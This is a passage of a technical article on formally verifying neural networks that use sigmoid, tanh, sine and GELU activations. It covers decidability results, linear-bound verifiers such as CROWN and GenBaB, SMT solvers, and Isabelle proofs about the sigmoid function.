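Macintyre and Wilkie showed that if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, an algorithm can tell whether an equation between polynomials in x₁, …, xₙ and their exponentials has a real solution. They then showed that such an algorithm is enough to solve Tarski's problem, which would make verifying sigmoid and tanh networks decidable. They also proved that Tarski's problem has an algorithm exactly when a weaker form of Schanuel's conjecture is true, so a proof that no algorithm exists would disprove Schanuel's conjecture.

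Berarducci and Gallinaro prove the same result differently. Their axioms describe an ordered field in which every bounded, non-empty set definable by a formula has a least upper bound, together with a function exp that is its own derivative and equals 1 at 0. Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, they prove that every sentence of the theory can be proved or disproved from these axioms. We can then decide any sentence by listing all proofs from the axioms until we find one of the sentence or its negation.

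The axioms are true of the real numbers whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is, so this procedure is a sound verifier for sigmoid networks, meaning it never gives a wrong answer. We need the conjecture only to know that the procedure always stops. It is impractical because there is no useful limit on how long it might take.

Tarski's problem still appears to be open in 2026. Bollig's lecture notes from April list its status as unknown, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) describes decidability with the exponential as a conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro's June version still depends on Schanuel's conjecture, which D'Aquino and Eterović also treat as an unproved assumption.

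### Sine

Sine is harder to reason about than the exponential, at least over the whole real line. Isac and colleagues cite Daniel Richardson's proof that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication, exp, sin and the constants π and log 2 is undecidable.

Sine is a problem because it crosses zero infinitely often. A number n is an integer exactly when sin(π·n) = 0, so formulas with sine and multiplication can express whether a polynomial equation has integer solutions. No algorithm can answer all questions of that form. The integers can't be defined this way using the real exponential, because Wilkie's results imply that any set of real numbers definable with it is a finite union of intervals and single points.

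The proof of undecidability doesn't apply when the inputs are bounded, as they are in most verification queries. Since the weights are fixed, bounded inputs also bound the weighted sum at every neuron, so sine is only evaluated on a bounded interval. It has finitely many zeros there, so the trick captures only finitely many integers, which an algorithm can check one at a time. This alone doesn't give us an algorithm for answering the queries.

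### Allowing a small error

The problem becomes much easier if we accept a small error. In the two-neuron example, the slope of the sigmoid is always between 0 and 1/4, so the slope of N is always between −1/4 and 1/4. We can evaluate N at 101 points from −1 to 2, spaced 0.03 apart. Every input in this range is within 0.015 of one of these points, so its output differs from the output there by at most 0.00375. None of the 101 outputs exceeds 0.245, so N(x) is below 0.249 throughout this range, which proves the property.

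This shows why an algorithm exists, but it doesn't scale to many inputs. With ten values for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, we would have to check 10⁷⁸⁴ points.

Isac and colleagues describe the general version as a reachability problem. For a network N with one output, the exact problem is whether some allowed input x gives N(x) ≥ 0. With an error tolerance ε, the condition becomes N(x) ≥ −ε. They cite a 2018 result by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska that the tolerant problem is NP-complete for activation functions with bounded slope, including ReLU and sigmoid. Tolerant queries about sigmoid networks are therefore in the same complexity class as exact queries about ReLU networks.

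Isac and colleagues also prove that any query with a linear property can become a reachability problem on a slightly larger network. They build the property out of extra neurons. To express "u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0", they add the output

−ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v)

which is at least 0 exactly when both conditions hold. To express u < 0, they add an input s between 0 and 1, excluding 0, and require −u − s ≥ 0. The tolerance then applies only to the final output. They note that a more intuitive definition would allow an error at every neuron, and they leave the relation between the two for future work.

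Delta-complete solvers, such as the SMT solver dReal, allow an error in every constraint. They give one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original query has no solution, so there is no violation.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that a solution exists once we loosen every constraint by a small amount δ. The original query may or may not have one.

Ivanov and colleagues show that verification is decidable in this weaker sense for sigmoid networks of any depth. For their experiments, they chose the tool Flow\* over dReach because it scaled better, although only dReach guarantees decidability in this sense.

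Whether a tolerance δ is small enough depends on the margin by which the property holds, which is about 0.005 for the two-neuron property. If δ is 0.001, the two sigmoid equations and the final comparison can together shift the result by at most 0.003. This is less than the margin, so a delta-complete solver must return "unsatisfiable", which proves the exact property. If δ is 0.01, the solver may return "δ-satisfiable" even though there is no violation, and the user has to try again with a smaller δ. In a deep network, later weights can magnify the error from each neuron, so δ may have to be far smaller than the margin.

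No positive δ is small enough when the margin is zero. For example, the left side of the property σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1 always equals 1, so every loosened version of the query has a solution, even though a line of algebra proves the property.

When a query asks whether the output exceeds some limit on a bounded set of inputs, repeated attempts can settle every case except ties like this. If the property holds with a positive margin, a small enough δ is enough to prove it. If some input exceeds the limit, a fine enough search will find a violation. Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, so in practice the lack of a decision procedure is a smaller problem than running time.

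### What a stronger logic changes

Higher-order logic can express all these queries, but that doesn't make them decidable, and the logic as a whole has no decision procedure.

This is because higher-order logic can define the natural numbers. A number n is natural if P(n) is true for every predicate P such that P(0) is true and P(k) always implies P(k + 1). Higher-order logic can therefore express every statement about adding and multiplying natural numbers, and Kurt Gödel's work implies that no algorithm can decide all of these.

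There is also no sound proof system that proves every true statement about natural numbers with proofs a computer can check. If there were, we could decide any such statement by listing all the proofs until we found one for the statement or its negation, and we know that no procedure can decide them all.

This holds under the standard semantics, in which "every predicate" covers all possible predicates. Under Leon Henkin's weaker semantics, which allows models with only some of the predicates, the usual rules are complete, but no algorithm can decide which formulas are valid.

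Proof search is also harder in higher-order logic. To apply a theorem about every function, a prover has to find the right function to substitute. In first-order logic, where variables stand only for individual values, an algorithm called unification finds suitable substitutions and always terminates, but no algorithm can do this for every higher-order problem.

However, sigmoid queries are probably hard because finding a proof or refutation is difficult, rather than because of incompleteness. The axioms that Berarducci and Gallinaro use are facts about the real numbers and the exponential function that can be proved in Isabelle/HOL. So if Schanuel's conjecture is true, every exact query about a sigmoid or tanh network has either a proof or a refutation in higher-order logic, though it could be enormous for a large network.

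Incompleteness matters more for properties that involve natural numbers, such as claims about input sequences of any length. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time. For those with ReLU neurons and a sigmoid output, Bollig proves that no algorithm can always determine whether some sequence gives an output above 1/2.

For a single feed-forward network, the harder part is finding a proof. The exact proof of the two-neuron property took only a few lines because someone thought of replacing eˣ with t, and provers have no general method for finding such steps.

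## Verifying smooth functions automatically with linear bounds

The exact proof of the two-neuron property depended on someone spotting a substitution. Automatic verifiers don't need one because they approximate, replacing each curve with a simpler shape that contains it and trying to prove the property for everything inside that shape. If the proof succeeds, the property also holds for the real network. Failure is inconclusive, so the verifier has to try again with a tighter shape.

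### Interval propagation

The simplest shape is a box. Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the largest possible weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The smallest sum uses the opposite limits. If the sum z lies between l and u, then σ(z) lies between σ(l) and σ(u), because the sigmoid never decreases. Tanh works the same way, but GELU needs an extra check for the dip near −0.75.

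In the two-neuron example, x runs from −1 to 2, so σ(x) lies between 0.269 and 0.881. The second neuron's weighted sum runs from −2 to 1, so σ(x − 1) lies between 0.119 and 0.731. This gives

N(x) ≤ 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762,

which is three times the limit of 1/4. The bound is poor because it combines the first neuron's value at x = 2 with the second neuron's value at x = −1, although both neurons receive the same x.

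Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the bound, but the proof needs many pieces. On a piece from p to p + h, the bound is σ(p + h) − σ(p − 1), the difference between the sigmoid's values at two points 1 + h apart. It is largest when the two points are symmetric around 0, where it equals tanh((1 + h)/4). This stays below 1/4 only if h is less than about 0.02165, so proving the property takes 139 equal pieces. A similar network with two inputs could need 139² pieces, or more than 19,000.

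### Tangents and chords

A linear relaxation instead encloses the curve between two straight lines, so the bound on each neuron's output still depends on its input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method of this kind for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan.

The sigmoid is convex to the left of 0, where it bends upwards, and concave to the right, where it bends downwards. A tangent to a concave curve lies above the curve, and a chord between two of its points lies below. On a convex curve the two swap places. CROWN therefore picks its lines by where the interval from l to u lies:

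| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 (concave) | tangent at any point of the interval | chord between the two ends |
| u ≤ 0 (convex) | chord between the two ends | tangent at any point of the interval |
| l < 0 < u (mixed) | line from the left end that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0 | line from the right end that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0 |

For the upper line on a mixed interval, d has to satisfy

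(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

This equation has no closed-form solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If d falls beyond u, the chord is a valid upper line. The lower line follows the same rule with the two ends exchanged. Tanh and arctan have the same S-shape, so the same rules apply to them.

### Substituting the lines backwards

Suppose we want a lower bound on some quantity h, such as the score of the correct digit minus the score of a wrong one. CROWN starts at the output and works back towards the input. Partway through, it has a bound of the form

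h ≥ A₁y₁ + … + Aₙyₙ + c,

where yⱼ = σ(zⱼ) is the output of neuron j in some layer. Each yⱼ has a lower line pⱼzⱼ + qⱼ and an upper line Pⱼzⱼ + Qⱼ.

If Aⱼ is positive, replacing yⱼ with its lower line can only make the right-hand side smaller, so the inequality still holds. If Aⱼ is negative, the upper line has this effect. The coefficient of zⱼ is then Aⱼpⱼ or AⱼPⱼ, and the constant changes by Aⱼqⱼ or AⱼQⱼ. The weighted sums are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN can substitute them without any loss. It repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain:

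h ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + c.

For a robustness query with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

a·x₀ − ε·(|a₁| + … + |a_d|) + c.

If this is positive, the wrong digit can never score higher than the correct one. The same procedure gives an upper bound on h when the two lines are swapped.

CROWN uses the limits l and u of every neuron to choose its lines. It computes these limits by running the same procedure for each layer in turn, as if that layer were the output. For m layers of n neurons each, the amount of computation grows in proportion to m²n³, while exact search can take exponential time. CROWN could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

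Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that curved activation functions add about 20% to the running time compared with ReLU. Their timings for the larger network are consistent with this, showing an overhead of 16% to 25%, but the overhead on the smaller network was 28% to 40%.

### The two-neuron property again

In N(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1), the first neuron has coefficient +1 and the second −1. We therefore bound N from above using the upper line of the first neuron and the lower line of the second. We can avoid mixed intervals by cutting the input range at 0 and 1, where the weighted sums x and x − 1 change sign.

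- **From 0 to 1**, σ(x) is concave and σ(x − 1) is convex, so both lines are tangents. At x = 0.5 they are 0.6225 + 0.2350·(x − 0.5) and 0.3775 + 0.2350·(x − 0.5). The slopes are equal, so x cancels and N(x) ≤ 0.2449.
- **From −1 to 0**, both curves are convex. The chord for the first neuron is 0.5 + 0.2311x, and a tangent for the second is 0.1824 + 0.1491·(x + 0.5). Subtracting gives N(x) ≤ 0.2430 + 0.0819x, which is at most 0.2430.
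- **From 1 to 2**, the bound is again 0.2430, because N(x) = N(1 − x).

Three pieces therefore do the work of 139 boxes. With CROWN's rule for mixed intervals, even one piece is enough. On the full range from −1 to 2, the first neuron's upper line starts at (−1, 0.2689), touches the sigmoid at about 0.488 and has slope 0.23568. The second neuron's lower line is its mirror image and has the same slope. Subtracting them gives

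N(x) ≤ 0.26894 + 0.23568·(x + 1) − 0.73106 − 0.23568·(x − 2) = 0.2449.

This proves the property in one pass. The example is unusually favourable because the output peaks at x = 0.5 and both lines almost touch their curves there.

### Which lines are best

Lines that fit each neuron closely don't always give the best bound for the whole network. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, show this with a network that has two inputs between −1 and 1. Their property amounts to

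7·σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) > 0.

Both weighted sums run from −2 to 2. CROWN's rule for mixed intervals gives lines with slope 0.204, and the resulting lower bound is −0.079, which proves nothing. Tangents at the two ends of the interval have a slope of only about 0.10 and leave a much wider gap around the curve, yet their lower bound is 0.177. (With less rounding I get −0.075 and 0.164, so the conclusion is the same.)

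The true minimum is 0.334, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where the first sigmoid's weighted sum is −2. The flatter line touches the sigmoid there, while the steeper line is 0.055 below it, and the weight of 7 multiplies this error. In the two-neuron example, the steeper lines give the tighter bound, since tangents at the ends of the interval would only give N(x) ≤ 0.447.

No fixed rule is best for every network. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared three tools on 20 networks, one gave the best bounds on 13 and another on the remaining seven. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, report a similar pattern for CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods that bound sigmoid and tanh with different lines. CROWN verified more instances on all four of their sigmoid networks for handwritten digits, while DeepPoly did better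 on two of the four tanh networks.

Newer tools search for lines that improve the final bound. α-CROWN, for example, treats the choice of line as a parameter and adjusts it by gradient descent. In the example with the weight of 7, using the flatter line for the first sigmoid and the steeper one for the second raises the lower bound to 0.307. Finding the best lines for a whole network is a non-convex optimisation problem, so gradient descent may not find them. The resulting bound is still sound, because every candidate line bounds the curve.

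### Branch and bound for curved functions

When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the query into smaller cases. For a long time, most tools did this only for ReLU neurons, which become exactly linear after one split at zero. From 2020, VeriNet could also split sigmoid and tanh neurons. GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues published at the TACAS conference in 2025, extends splitting to almost any non-linear function in a network, including multiplication. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

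GenBaB first tries to prove the property with linear bounds alone. If this fails, it keeps a pool of unsolved cases, each with its own limits on the neurons. It takes a case from the pool, chooses a neuron with limits l and u, and splits the interval between them at a point p. It then draws new bounding lines for each half, which are tighter because the intervals are shorter, and recomputes the output bound. It drops the cases it can now prove and returns the others to the pool. The property is proven when the pool is empty. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

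Zero is the only sensible place to split a ReLU, but curved functions offer a choice. Take a sine neuron whose weighted sum lies between −2 and 3. The midpoint is 0.5, but GenBaB splits at 1.52, close to the crest of the wave. It picks the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines:

∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dz

Solving this problem at every split would be slow, so GenBaB solves it in advance for a grid of possible limits between −5 and 5 and stores the answers in a lookup table. During verification it uses the entry closest to the actual limits, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for the networks with multiplication. Each table works for every query about its network.

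GenBaB also has to decide which neuron to split. Recomputing the output bound for every candidate would take too much computation, so GenBaB estimates it with a method called "Bound Propagation with Shortcuts" (BBPS). Splitting a neuron changes only the lines that bound the functions directly after it. BBPS combines these new lines with the coefficients already stored for later layers to bound the output in terms of the candidate neuron. It then replaces the neuron with a linear bound in terms of the network's inputs, which the first pass also stored, and so skips the layers between the neuron and the inputs.

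An older heuristic, adapted from ReLU networks, stops one layer before the candidate and drops the remaining linear terms. With midpoint splits, it proved 9 of 100 instances on the sine network with four layers of 100 neurons. BBPS raised the number to 56, and the lookup table raised it to 60.

### Results with and without branching

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mainly on small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. They trained the networks to resist such changes, because ordinary networks are so easy to fool that verification would work only for much smaller changes.

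They also removed every test case that basic CROWN could already prove or for which an attack found a counterexample, and kept up to 100 of the rest. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds. In the table, "4 × 100" means four layers of 100 neurons. "Without branching" means α,β-CROWN with optimised lines but no splitting.

| Network | Instances | Proven without branching | Proven by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
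| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 100 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 100 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 65 |
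| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |

GenBaB settled 58 of 100 fairly hard cases, and the true answer for the other 42 is unknown. Because of the filtering, 58% is not the share of all images on which the sigmoid network is provably robust.

Branching helps less as the networks grow, and larger changes to the pixels can also reduce its benefit. At 8/255, it raised the number of proven instances only from 34 to 35 for the small GELU network, but from 2 to 22 for the sine network.

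The transformer results provide little evidence about curved functions, although they look like the most impressive in the table. These transformers use ReLU as their activation function, with exponentials, divisions and products in other parts. Shi and colleagues proved 47, 70, 63 and 55 instances by splitting only the ReLU neurons, and splitting everything else as well added only one or two per network.

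The benefit is clearer on the power-grid benchmark mentioned earlier, which contains sine and sigmoid functions. An attack found a counterexample to one of its 23 queries, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without branching, α,β-CROWN proved 16. Splitting only the ReLU neurons gave 18 or 21, depending on the method for choosing which neurons to split.

Branching also doesn't always help. On two of the eight sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, it proved nothing new. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because the networks hadn't been trained to be robust.

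More recent work has made the same bounds easier to use in other programs. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, present a C++ version of CROWN and α-CROWN, which previously existed only in Python. On the 2025 competition queries that Luna supports, they report that its bounds are at least as tight as those of the standard Python library and that it runs faster overall. But the sigmoid is the only curved function Luna supports, and it can optimise the lines only for ReLU.

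### SMT solvers that support the exponential function

Another automatic method is to use an SMT solver that accepts the exponential function directly, such as iSAT. iSAT uses interval constraint propagation, which is stronger than plain interval propagation because it also passes information backwards, from a neuron's output to its input.

In the two-neuron example, we ask for an x with y₁ − y₂ > 1/4. Since y₁ is at most 0.881, y₂ must be below 0.631. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid gives x − 1 < 0.536, so x < 1.536. Applying the same reasoning to the lower limit of y₂ gives x > −0.536. This shrinks the range of x from [−1, 2] to [−0.536, 1.536], and we can repeat the steps with the new limits. After about 19 rounds, the lower limit passes the upper one, which proves that no such x exists. If the limits stop shrinking before that happens, iSAT splits a variable's interval and continues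 with one half at a time.

Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, compared three ways to represent a sigmoid:

- a built-in rule for the sigmoid and its inverse
- the equation 1 = y·(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which uses iSAT's existing rules for the exponential and multiplication
- a row of boxes, each half a unit wide, that cover the curve

They trained 16 networks with 24 to 500 hidden neurons to decide when a train should brake, and ran four queries on each with a four-hour limit per query. Of the 64 runs, 36 finished with the built-in rule, compared with 32 with the equation and 26 with the boxes.

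They then asked whether each network always brakes when the train ahead is closer than the safety distance. The built-in rule proved this for six of the 16 networks, the largest of which had 200 hidden neurons. The equation proved it for two. On two larger networks for handwritten digits, each method proved about a third of 360 queries and ran out of time on the rest. Moradkhani's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, also applies iSAT to such networks.

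The solver dReal, which allows a small error in every constraint, accepts an even wider range of functions. *Generate and Verify* (2020) used dReal because it can represent convolutions, tanh, sigmoid and softmax.

A third approach reuses solvers for linear arithmetic. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) starts with very few constraints on the exponential function and adds linear ones step by step. When the solver returns values that don't fit the real curve, a new tangent or chord can rule them out. This resembles CROWN, except that lines are added only as needed.

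Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, gained a similar refinement for sigmoid networks in 2022. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, it proved 65, 75 and 63 of 100 instances on three networks that classify digits, while GenBaB proved 71, 83 and 92. On a fourth network, Marabou's reported total was 96 proofs, but an attack had found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

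### Straight pieces and Taylor models

We can also approximate a sigmoid network with a piecewise linear one and check it with a ReLU verifier. To keep the result sound, we have to add an error term for the difference between the curve and its replacement. A chord across an interval of width w differs from the sigmoid by at most about 0.012·w². With pieces half a unit wide, the error per neuron is at most 0.003. In the two-neuron example the two errors add up, and the bound becomes 0.2509, slightly too high to prove the property. With pieces a quarter of a unit wide, the bound falls to 0.2464, which is low enough.

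The drawback is the number of cases. A ReLU has two pieces, but this sigmoid needs 12 over a range of three units, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each neuron. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early method of this kind that was tested on fewer than ten neurons. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the number of cases also explains why their row of boxes performed so badly.

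Leaving out the error term makes the problem easier, but the proof then covers the approximation instead of the original network. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) replaces tanh with hard tanh because most solvers can't handle exponentials. The two functions differ by up to 0.24, so a result about the hard tanh network may not hold for the tanh network.

Taylor models use polynomials instead of straight lines. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error, so it can follow a curve more closely than a line can. Verisig, the tool by Ivanov and colleagues, uses them through a detour. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation

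σ′(z) = σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)),

which contains only a polynomial. Verisig therefore rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete jumps. A solver for such systems, Flow\*, then follows the neurons' values with Taylor models. This is most useful when the network controls a machine, because the machine's own equations of motion can go into the same model.

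### Do solvers support only ReLU?

Desmartin and colleagues remarked that solvers usually support only functions like ReLU. This was fair for general SMT solvers in 2022, although iSAT and dReal were exceptions. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* made nearly the same statement that year.

It was already out of date as a description of automatic verification in general, because CROWN had handled sigmoid and tanh since 2018. ERAN, which Desmartin and colleagues name as an example of a specialised verifier, also supports both functions. GenBaB has since added sine, GELU and products of variables. To have an advantage over these tools, a theorem prover would therefore need to prove something they can't or give a stronger guarantee.

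### What curved functions still cost

Halving an interval only cuts the gap between a chord and the sigmoid to roughly a quarter of its size, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron repeatedly. Errors from early layers also widen the intervals in later layers, which loosens the linear bounds there.

Each new function also needs its own bounds, which somebody has to work out and prove correct. The rules for the sigmoid don't carry over directly to GELU, which is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that range. Shi and colleagues therefore treat intervals on one side of zero like those of an S-shaped function. For intervals that contain zero, they use the chord as the upper line and a tangent as the lower one, with a binary search to find the range of points where the tangent stays below the curve. Sine needed a longer case analysis because it has many peaks, and multiplication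 needed planes instead of lines. In Luna, a programmer who adds an operation must write code to read it from the network file, compute its intervals and relax it. Shi and colleagues also cite LinSyn, a tool that tries to find linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions automatically.

This kind of verifier may never stop if a property holds without a margin. For the earlier example σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1, on inputs from 0 to 1, the best pair of upper lines gives a bound of 1.007. Cutting the interval in half lowers the bound to 1.002, and further cuts bring it closer to 1 but never to exactly 1.

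## What higher-order logic can state and prove about any activation function

In higher-order logic, we can prove a single theorem about all activation functions with some property, such as never decreasing, instead of working out new bounds for each function. To apply the theorem to a new function, we only have to check that it has the property.

### One definition for every activation function

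In higher-order logic, one function can be an argument of another, which makes a layer easy to define:

layer(a, W, b, x) = the vector with entries a(zᵢ), where z = W·x + b

Here a is the activation function, W the weight matrix, b the bias vector and x the input. Setting a to ReLU or σ gives a ReLU or sigmoid layer with the same weights. A network is a list of such layers, so different layers can use different activation functions.

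CheckINN, the library that Desmartin and colleagues wrote for Imandra, defines fully connected layers in this way. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) defines layers slightly differently in Isabelle/HOL. Each layer stores only the name of its activation function, and the network has a table that maps names to functions. Users can add an unusual function to the table without changing the definition of a layer.

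Brucker and Stell's Isabelle theory defines 27 activation functions for single neurons, most of them in one line. For example, the sigmoid is 1/(1 + exp(−v)). The theory includes the tanh approximation of GELU but not exact GELU, although they point out that another Isabelle library has the error function it needs. Eight of the 27 replace the exponential with a Taylor polynomial, which changes the function. With a polynomial of degree 2, the Taylor version of the sigmoid gives 1/6 at v = 4 instead of 0.982.

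Defining a function in the prover is easy, but its properties must then be proved from the definition. Brucker and Stell also have a table of derivatives, which has no entry for ReLU because ReLU has no derivative at 0. The table also omits the GELU approximation and the sigmoid, though both are differentiable everywhere. The sigmoid's derivative can be obtained from that of the logistic function, which they do have, because they prove that the sigmoid is a special case of it. The derivative of the GELU approximation still has to be proved.

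### The sigmoid in Isabelle

Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, did much of this work for the sigmoid. They start from a one-line definition:

sigmoid = (λx. exp(x) / (1 + exp(x)))

The symbol λx means "the function that maps x to". Even the familiar alternative 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) needs a short proof, which multiplies the numerator and denominator by e⁻ˣ. They then prove that the sigmoid lies strictly between 0 and 1 and always increases, and that its first two derivatives are

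σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ).

Automatic tools rely on facts like these. The previous section used a limit of about 0.012·w² on the gap between the sigmoid and a chord across an interval of width w. That limit is w²/8 times the maximum absolute value of σ″, which is √3/18, or about 0.096.

Bryant and colleagues also prove a formula for every higher derivative. The n-th derivative of σ is

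Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · (k − 1)! · S(n + 1, k) · σᵏ, with k running from 1 to n + 1.

S(n + 1, k) is a Stirling number of the second kind, which counts the ways to divide n + 1 objects into k non-empty groups. For n = 2 these numbers are 1, 3 and 1, so the formula gives σ − 3σ² + 2σ³, which is σ″ multiplied out.

The proof is by induction on n. Differentiating σᵏ gives k·σᵏ − k·σᵏ⁺¹, so each power of σ in the next derivative collects contributions from two terms of the current one. They combine into the right coefficient because Stirling numbers obey the rule

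S(n + 2, k) = k·S(n + 1, k) + S(n + 1, k − 1).

Since every derivative is a polynomial in σ, every derivative is continuous, which makes the sigmoid smooth in the mathematician's sense.

Isabelle's library defines limits through "filters", an abstract notion that covers many kinds of limit. Bryant and colleagues found the resulting proof goals awkward, so they proved that the library's definition of a limit at infinity is equivalent to the textbook one. In the textbook definition, for every ε > 0 there is a number M such that f(x) is within ε of the limit for all x ≥ M. For the sigmoid, whose limit at infinity is 1, M = ln(1/ε) works because 1 − σ(x) is less than e⁻ˣ. They also show that σ tends to 0 as x → −∞ and that σ′ tends to 0 as x → ±∞.

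The proofs are in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library for Isabelle, under the title *Sigmoid Universal Approximation*. Other Isabelle users can build on them without redoing them.

### A theorem about every sigmoidal function

Bryant and colleagues prove their main result for every bounded sigmoidal function. They call a function "sigmoidal" if it tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞, and they define this property in Isabelle as a predicate on functions.

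The theorem is a version of the universal approximation theorem. For any bounded sigmoidal function σ, any continuous function f on an interval from a to b, and any ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons all use σ, that stays within ε of f on the whole interval.

The proof builds the network as a staircase. In σ(w(x − p)), a large weight w makes the rise from 0 to 1 so steep that the neuron is almost a step at the point p. Divide the interval into N equal parts of width h, with x₁ = a, x₂ = a + h and so on up to xₙ₊₁ = b for n = N, and add one more point x₀ = a − h. The network is

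G(x) = f(a)·σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σ [f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁)]·σ(w(x − xₖ)), with k running from 2 to N + 1.

The first neuron's output is already close to 1 at the start of the interval, so G begins near f(a). At each later grid point, another neuron adds the change in f since the previous point.

The error has two sources. Neurons whose steps are far from x aren't exactly 0 or 1, and a larger w brings them closer. The staircase also differs from f between grid points, and a larger N reduces that difference. To keep the total below ε, the proof sets

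η = ε / (max|f| + 2·max|σ| + 2),

where max stands for the largest value, or more precisely the least upper bound. It then chooses a grid so fine that f changes by less than η from one point to the next, and a w so large that the distant neurons are within 1/N of 0 or 1.

The Isabelle proof has about 1,350 lines, and roughly two-thirds of them deal with these two errors, partly because σ can be any bounded sigmoidal function, including a step function. With a step function, some of the sums in the proof consist entirely of zeros, so strict inequalities between them fail. Bryant and colleagues had to treat such cases separately.

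The worked example is the function |x − 0.3| + 0.3·sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.01. The recipe gives N = 6,925, which means 6,926 neurons, and w must be at least 61,237. A smaller network may well work, since the proof only shows that this many neurons are enough.

The theorem also applies indirectly to ReLU and GELU, which aren't sigmoidal because they grow without limit. If a is either of these functions, the two-neuron function a(x) − a(x − 1) is bounded and sigmoidal, since it tends to 0 on the left and to x − (x − 1) = 1 on the right. Because σ is a variable that stands for a function, we can substitute this two-neuron function for it and get an approximation theorem for ReLU and GELU networks with twice as many hidden neurons. We only have to prove the two limits and the bound.

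Bryant and colleagues describe their result as directly usable in verified AI pipelines, which seems optimistic. The theorem shows what sigmoid networks can represent, but it covers only functions of one variable and uses weights that come from a formula. Verification starts with weights that training has already produced, and proving that a good network exists doesn't establish any property of a trained one.

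### The two-neuron property by the mean value theorem

The derivative σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is more useful for verification. It gives a very short proof that N(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1) never exceeds 1/4.

Take any real number x. By the mean value theorem, the difference between the values of a differentiable function at two points equals the distance between the points times the function's slope somewhere in between. Here the distance is 1, so there is a number c between x − 1 and x with

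N(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1) = σ′(c).

Write s for σ(c). Then

σ′(c) = s(1 − s) = 1/4 − (s − 1/2)² ≤ 1/4,

because a square is never negative. This completes the proof.

This is a worked example on paper, and no prover has checked it. A formal version should be short, because Isabelle has the mean value theorem and Bryant and colleagues supply the derivative. The proof covers every real x, not just the range from −1 to 2, and needs no splitting, whereas interval propagation needed 139 pieces. Linear bounds with CROWN's rule also needed only one piece, but they cover only that range.

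The same argument proves a more general theorem. For every differentiable function a whose slope never exceeds m, and every d ≥ 0,

a(x) − a(x − d) ≤ m·d.

The largest slope of tanh is 1. The largest slope of exact GELU is about 1.129, at x = √2, so the output of the GELU version of the two-neuron network never exceeds 1.129. The output's actual maximum is about 1.113.

ReLU has no slope at 0, so the mean value theorem doesn't apply to it directly. We can replace the condition on the slope with an inequality that doesn't mention derivatives:

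|a(u) − a(v)| ≤ D·|u − v| for all u and v.

A function that satisfies this is called Lipschitz with constant D. ReLU satisfies it with D = 1, so the ReLU version of N never exceeds 1. We still have to consider separate cases to prove the inequality for ReLU, but only once rather than for every neuron.

However, the proof for the sigmoid works partly because the limit of 1/4 is loose enough for the mean value argument. The true maximum of N is about 0.2449. The mean value argument could not have proved N(x) ≤ 0.247, but the linear bounds in the previous section could have.

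### Networks with non-negative weights

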